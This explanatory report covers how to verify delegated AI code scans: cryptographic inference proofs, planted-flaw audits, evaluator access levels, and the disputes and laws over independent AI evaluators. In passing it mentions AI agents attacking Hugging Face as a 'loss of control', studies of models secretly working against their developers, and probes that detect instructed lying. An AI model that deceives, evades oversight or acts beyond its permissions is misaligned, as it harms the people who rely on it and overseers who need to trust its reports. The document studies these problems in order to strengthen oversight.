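These proofs used to be impractical for large models. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. On 2 November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that handles about 110 tokens per second with the same model. At that rate, 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds on average.

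Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the other measurements. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Across all runs, making the proofs used 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

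One use Anthropic suggests for FlashProve is addressing the problem that curl's maintainers had. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* gives the example of a developer who wants to confirm that an advanced cybersecurity model checked a software library. Anthropic has no current plans to use FlashProve for Claude.

FlashProve could not yet cover a scan like curl's. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, while an agent may need to read several source files at once. By default, each proof also checks only one token of the answer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) covers whole answers and up to 16,384 tokens, but its proofs do not hide the weights, which someone could reconstruct after about 20,000 proofs. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

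The table compares the published results. The costs are not directly comparable, because each system proves something different.

| System | Model tested | Cost of a proof | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | 72 to 94 times ordinary GPU time | One token by default, or a whole reply under looser rules |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion) | 41 to 50 times ordinary computing time | The whole reply |
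| Lim and Yong's system | Llama-2-70B (70 billion) | 21 minutes | 5 of 163 chunks |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion) | 7.5 minutes of GPU time | A random sample of the calculation |

FlashProve and Sable both produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding is too unpredictable for an exact proof. In Sable's tests, this version and the ordinary one chose the same top token at only 86.3 percent of positions. If each position were independent, a 20-token reply would match throughout about 5 percent of the time. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's version at every position. A developer would therefore have to use the whole-number version in the test, and the result would apply to that version.

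Song tries to avoid this by checking samples of the calculation as the normal service performs it. At the default settings, however, a provider could skip almost half the computation and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch a provider that substitutes a cheaper model for a whole answer, and stricter settings require more samples. Song, an independent researcher, has completed full proofs only for small models. The design also does not try to verify that outside tools return true results.

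Cost may be a smaller obstacle than these restrictions. Solberg puts the cost of proving 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, so proving a million tokens in separate pieces of that length would cost about $16. Proofs would cost more for a much larger model or for the long contexts that agents use, but an auditor would need them only for a sample of the run.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a way to do this without warning the developer. The developer commits to its model and stores about one kilobyte of data per token for every request, so a transcript of three million tokens would require about three gigabytes. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer and asks for a proof only after getting the answers. The developer cannot give the auditor special treatment, because it doesn't know which requests will need a proof.

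### Watching, repeating and planting flaws

Other checks need no cryptography. The recipient could watch the run over a shared screen and see who chose the files, what the operator typed and when a person stepped in. This would have shown what "hand-driven analysis" meant in the curl report. To confirm that the run was live, the recipient could give the operator a random phrase to include in the first prompt. But watching takes hours, and the observer still has to trust that the model named on the screen is the one running.

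Anthropic's rules also bar an approved operator's clients from seeing the model's raw output, so the observer would need Anthropic's permission or approved access of their own.

A second operator could repeat the run with the same harness and budget but without seeing the first results. The transcripts will differ, so an auditor should compare the findings. If each of five reported flaws has a 50 percent chance of turning up again, a repeat run will miss all five only about 3 percent of the time. Finding two or three would be normal, and finding none would need an explanation. The second operator also needs access to the model, and repeating the run roughly doubles the cost.

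Repeating a run doesn't show how many flaws both operators missed, but planting known flaws can help estimate that. An engineer adds the flaws to a private copy of the code, and the operator scans it without knowing where they are. If the run finds 14 of 20 planted flaws, its measured recall is 70 percent. With so few flaws, the 95 percent Wilson interval is wide, from about 48 to 85 percent. Finding 28 of 40 would narrow it to about 55 to 82 percent, and finding 70 of 100 to about 60 to 78 percent.

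The result can also help estimate how many flaws remain. If the same run finds six real flaws that nobody knew about, and its recall is 70 percent, the code probably contained about nine. Uncertainty in the recall alone gives a range of 7 to 12 or 13 for that total.

These estimates assume that planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones. If the planted flaws are obvious, the model will look better than it is. It is more realistic to put back flaws that the project fixed after the model was trained. The copy should have no development history, and the model should have no internet access, because comparing the copy with the public version would reveal every change. Even then, the model may remember the original code well enough to notice a difference, so an auditor should look for signs of this in the transcript.

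### A delegated scan of a project like curl

An operator could combine these checks in a scan that volunteers can manage. The design below needs the maintainers, two operators, the developer and an auditor with permission to see the transcripts.

1. The maintainers choose a commit and write down which problems count as vulnerabilities.
2. The auditor prepares a private copy of the code with 40 recent flaws put back, and lodges a fingerprint of the list with the maintainers.
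3. The first operator tunes the harness on another project. The operators then publish a plan for three runs with equal budgets, two by the first operator and one by the second, and promise to report all of them.
4. Before each run, the auditor supplies a random phrase for the first prompt. A gateway logs every call, and the auditor receives the latest fingerprint every ten minutes. People may step in, but the log must record what they do.
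5. When a run ends, the operator lodges the final fingerprint and the complete list of candidates, including the rejected ones. Only then does the auditor open the list of planted flaws.
6. The auditor searches the whole log for human instructions. A public random number then selects 300 entries for closer checks, in which the auditor reruns the tools and the developer recomputes the model's outputs.
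7. The auditor removes the planted flaws from the findings and sends the rest to the maintainers with code to reproduce them. The maintainers publish their verdicts when it is safe.

Step 6 is the weakest because the developer would be checking its own model. An external evaluator could instead redo the computation on the developer's premises. Nobody has published error rates for this method on a Mythos-class model, so the auditor would first need some honest runs to set the threshold.

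Computing could cost little. For example, a run that used 20 million input tokens and one million output tokens would cost $625 at the price Anthropic set for its partners, and three such runs would cost less than $2,000. Human time would cost more. curl's security team needed several hours to assess five claims in May, so the auditor should remove the planted flaws from the list before the maintainers see it.

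This test could also help explain why a list of reported flaws is short. If the runs found most of the planted flaws but few new ones, curl probably had few flaws left of the kinds the auditor planted. If the planted flaws they missed were mainly in files the model never opened, the budget or the harness was probably at fault. Missed flaws in files the model had read closely would suggest a weakness in the model, unless the rejected candidates included those flaws, which would mean the operator's filter had removed them.

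Much of the record can be published without showing attackers where to look for flaws. The plan, the model snapshot, the state of the safeguards, the budget, the number of runs, the number of candidates and all the fingerprints can be public from the start. The recall on planted flaws can follow as soon as the auditor has calculated it.

The location of each new flaw, the code that reproduces it and the related parts of the transcript should stay confidential until users have had time to install a patch. Rejected candidates should also stay confidential, because some may be real. In May, the run examined the settings behind CVE-2026-8932 and wrongly dismissed them, so publishing its reasoning immediately could have pointed attackers to an unpatched flaw. A Merkle tree lets the operator release the harmless entries first and the others later, and lets readers check each one against the original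 fingerprint.

Some material, such as working exploits and the operator's own tools, may need to stay private for longer. The Canadian AI safety institute, whose position AISI summarises, supports withholding sensitive cybersecurity data while being open about the purpose and method of a test. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting some auditors read such material on the company's premises under a nondisclosure agreement, and publishing a redacted report. The operator should publish the reason for each redaction and a date for reviewing it.

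The parties also have to agree on how long to keep the evidence. Anthropic's usual 30 days is too short, so the contract should require the developer to keep its server logs and sampling seeds until the last flaw is public and the auditor has finished.

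## Who may audit, with what access, and who controls publication

An auditor running a scan like the one proposed for curl needs permission to read the transcripts, which in practice only the developer can give. The developer also decides what else the auditor sees and, under some contracts, what the auditor may publish.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues argue that an evaluator needs a developer to provide access to the model, information about it, and enough time. They combine these into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the previous one.

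| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box: queries, written reasoning, training snapshots, a version without refusals, control over safety classifiers | Grey-box: retraining on the evaluator's data, word probabilities, classifier responses | White-box: internal activations, custom training objectives, the classifiers themselves |
| Information | The model's standing instructions, sensitive topics in its training data, a list of safeguards, statements about internal tests | How the developer ran its internal tests, how it configures tools | Contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
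| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Release decisions that depend on the result |

Some evaluators have received even less than AL1. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In that time, testers can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but can't build new tests or repeat failed ones.

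Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is feasible because it is unlikely to create serious security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle the remaining risks. For example, a skilled evaluator could use word probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture. AL3 was more experimental, and as of January 2026 no external evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

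In this scheme, auditors get full transcripts of internal tests only at AL3, along with activations and custom training. An auditor of a code scan needs the transcripts much more than the activations. Developers can offer different levels on different dimensions, so Anthropic could release the transcript of one scan without letting anybody examine or retrain the model.

### Four levels of assurance

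Brundage and colleagues start from the reader's side and ask how much confidence an audit justifies. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the audit can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to one system and a little non-public information about it | Gaps between policy and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
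| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
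| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates, and Brundage and colleagues call them very uncertain.

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly relies on what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. At AAL-3, auditors follow training runs and releases as they happen. At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company will cheat if it can. This level is meant for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

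Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 could be achievable by mid-year. They estimated that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if developers and others invested heavily.

They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. The attack on Hugging Face supports their view. Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, so even an entirely correct audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed the danger.

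The investigation of that attack fits none of the levels. The investigators had more than a thousand raw transcripts, far more access than is usual at AAL-1, but only six days on the premises. In May, curl's maintainers had only a finished report, which is less access than the lowest level provides.

### Measuring what access is worth

Neither framework includes measurements of how much better an audit becomes with each additional kind of access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure this for three audit tasks. They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to act as the auditor, and varied three resources:

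- access, from the model's final answer alone to its raw scores and then its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation;
- data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts;
- computing power, represented by the size of the probe.

Each combination of resources was run 64 times. If two combinations give equally good audits, an auditor who is refused one resource can make up for it with another.

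**Fairness.** In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a model treats two groups. The measure is

Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2|

If a model gives one group an average approval score of 0.60 and another 0.45, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 answers at a time.

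Access to the hidden layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smaller probes. The gap is a difference between averages of the model's answers, so an auditor with enough answers has little need for access to the hidden layers.

The second task tested whether the probe could catch a dishonest developer manipulating answers. Suppose an auditor asks about a loan applicant whom the model would reject. The developer secretly runs the model on a similar applicant whom it would accept, and reports that answer instead. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, always choosing a substitute close to the original and hard to detect.

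On the scale used to score the probe, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the yes-or-no answer, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however much data or computing power it had. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. Going beyond about 100 queries per model helped little.

Access therefore mattered most here, but it did not solve the problem. The gains add up to an average of only about 0.7, although that average includes auditors with very little data. The simulated developer also handed over real internal signals, but from the wrong input. A developer could also try to invent the signals. Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder, but an auditor would need a capable probe and many samples to detect it.

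The third task was to detect lies told by four language models that anyone can download, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive, and the probe had to identify the lies without seeing those instructions.

Access to one hidden layer improved the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data could replace only part of the benefit of hidden-layer access. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of a probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. For Mistral's model, however, more data could make up for the missing layers.

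The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie two of the models' probes were no better than guessing. More training data often made this worse, probably because the probes learned the details of one kind of lie instead of signs of lying in general.

These results do not transfer directly to frontier agents. The classifiers in the first two tasks each had five inputs and 56 internal units, and answered one question at a time. An agent that scans curl reads thousands of lines, runs tools and acts on the results. The lie-detection task used much larger models, but in short exchanges from a benchmark. Better probes might also score higher with the same resources, so the scores are lower limits on what an auditor could achieve.

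The experiments complicate Charnock and colleagues' claim that one aspect of access cannot generally replace another. More queries can replace a look inside the model when testing for fairness, but not when testing for manipulated answers, which is closer to the situation of an auditor who suspects that an operator has edited the results. Goyal and colleagues say their method could also measure the value of logs and documents, which would be more useful for judging a delegated run, but they have not tried this.

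### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that this gives the companies leverage over what evaluators report (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). She said evaluators have privileged access and know that "it comes at a cost".

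In September, Anthropic announced Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. It chose Faculty before the two had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, said evaluators are only useful if people can trust their reports. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic added METR and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

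Anthropic's post says that an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Outsiders can't tell whether a consulting company depends on Anthropic unless they know how much other business it does with Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose all such relationships.

METR avoids the problem of fees by accepting no payment for its risk assessments. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens. METR still depends on these companies because it can't assess an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation. An evaluator that takes no fees also needs other funding, which limits how many organisations can do the same.

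thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its evaluators, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods to slow the movement of staff between auditors and developers. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the company under audit would have to fund the work. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

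### The dispute over publication

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But on 13 October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that in private talks both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The two people said that the companies had sought strict editorial control as recently as 5 October.

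The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An observer could discourage staff from speaking openly. A ban on working at two companies at once would protect secrets but reduce the already small number of qualified people available.

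Redaction is harder to settle, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a description of how a developer rewards a model during training could help a competitor and also explain why the model deceives its users. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer decides what is confidential, a clause like this can let it block publication.

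Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

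Both replies are consistent with the conduct Reuters described. Anthropic confirmed it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and a company that can redact anything confidential has considerable control even without the right to approve the whole text. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's position had appeared to soften by 8 October.

Two days after the report, Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers:

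| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague. Other METR researchers who work with Anthropic cannot see the embedded team's work.

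Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction went too far without revealing the redacted text. These terms are better than those of the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI could remove any non-public information. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement about text they can't see.

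SecureBio is in the first tier, where Anthropic's approval rule conflicts with Amodei's promise. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said that after the review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. A trial period is reasonable for a new partner handling dangerous information, but it gives the evaluator a reason to keep Anthropic happy during its first review.

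Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners have legal authority. A bank cannot choose its examiners or end their visit, whereas Anthropic selects its evaluators and gives them access voluntarily.

A reviewer can disclose its use of confidential evidence without publishing the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. METR tried to mark where such evidence had influenced its conclusions, and said it had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A similar note on a delegated scan could identify which conclusions rest on a transcript that readers cannot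 see.

### OpenAI's agreements and dismissals

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said it was offering some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs.

| Evaluator | Subject | Length and publication |
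|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards successful actions | A second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no publication of results about internal-only models |
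| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

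This rule protects readers from gossip and mistakes, but it could also suppress an employee's true but undocumented account. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, and that in many cases the company must approve each member of an evaluator's team. Mother Jones has its own dispute with OpenAI, which its parent organisation has sued.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators employee-like access. thezvi argued that the November terms fall well short of that promise, because the projects are brief, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

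The agreements still have value. thezvi considered the evaluators credible and the projects worthwhile, and OpenAI presented them as only a first phase. Within its assigned training run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. It can also examine misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, which outsiders could not do with a released product.

OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face report. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. All three saw the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise and said the terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

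One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in their access. Because Altman had already made a public commitment, Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", and nobody had a good answer. His account supports the claim that OpenAI was offering less than it had promised, but it doesn't establish whether the dismissals were justified.

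thezvi did not take a position on that question either, but warned that the dismissals could discourage other employees from helping evaluators. That could happen even if the three had broken a legitimate rule. Staff who don't know exactly what they may share will probably share less, so OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules for conversations with evaluators.

### Voluntary standards

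Evaluators have tried to agree among themselves on minimum conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard AEF-1 calls for evaluators to have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing. According to Charnock and colleagues, it also recommends that evaluators receive relevant information about the model's standing instructions, training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities, and that they be able to retrain the model if ordinary users can.

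In September 2026, evaluators published an open letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on access.

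OpenAI's position overlaps with these proposals. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent testing as open-ended work by outside teams using their own methods. In September 2026 the company added that developers and evaluators should agree on scope and access before testing, disclose methods and conflicts of interest, and let evaluators control their findings. It also wanted developers to be able to protect sensitive information. The evaluators' letter and OpenAI's position could therefore both support independent findings and still conflict over a particular redaction.

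These proposals mainly concern evaluators who work directly with a developer. In a delegated run, readers need to know that the person presenting the results did not run the test. A duty to disclose methods would cover this if it required the report to name the operator and describe the operator's relationship with the developer. A standard for delegated runs could let the recipient withhold the operator's name from the public, as Stenberg did, as long as an auditor knew it.

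The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives signed in late September, includes independent evaluation as one of its four measures, but the one-page text does not say how evaluators should work. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its November agreements, so even a vague public promise can have some effect.

### What the law requires

Goyal and colleagues cite rules in New York City, California and the European Union that require audits or similar assessments for some uses of AI, including hiring software, companion chatbots and large online platforms. The rules for frontier models are less demanding and give rights mostly to governments.

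The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide the most capable models. Its Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but doesn't define the word precisely. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring at least AL1, with 20 business days for most evaluations, though they acknowledge that others could interpret it differently.

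The Code also covers models already on the market. Signatories agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access, including to versions with the fewest safeguards, and to publish criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. Models that are at least as safe as ones already assessed are exempt. A security researcher can therefore apply for access under the Code, but the company chooses whom to accept.

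The European Commission has stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk across the EU, or if the documents a company has supplied are insufficient. It can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. This could allow a researcher whom the developer did not choose to examine a model. But nobody can insist on being appointed, and the Commission is unlikely to use this power to check one scan of one open-source program.

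California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. This duty does not apply to an operator who scans someone else's code, so it would not have revealed who ran Mythos on curl.

SB 53 also narrowly defines the incidents that developers must report. The definition covers death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and Goyal and colleagues note that the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify. The law protects safety employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. That list does not include outside evaluators, so an employee who reports the same concern to an embedded evaluator may have less protection.

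California can also go to court. In November it sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to produce internal records that it would not give an evaluator. The state would receive them as a party to the case, but the public would see only what became part of the public court record.

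Members of the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would require audits of frontier AI companies, but Goyal and colleagues still described it as a proposal in late November. Neither SB 53 nor the EU rules give an independent security researcher a right to use a restricted model or read the transcript of a run. A maintainer in Stenberg's position still has to ask the developer or operator for the transcript, and either can refuse.
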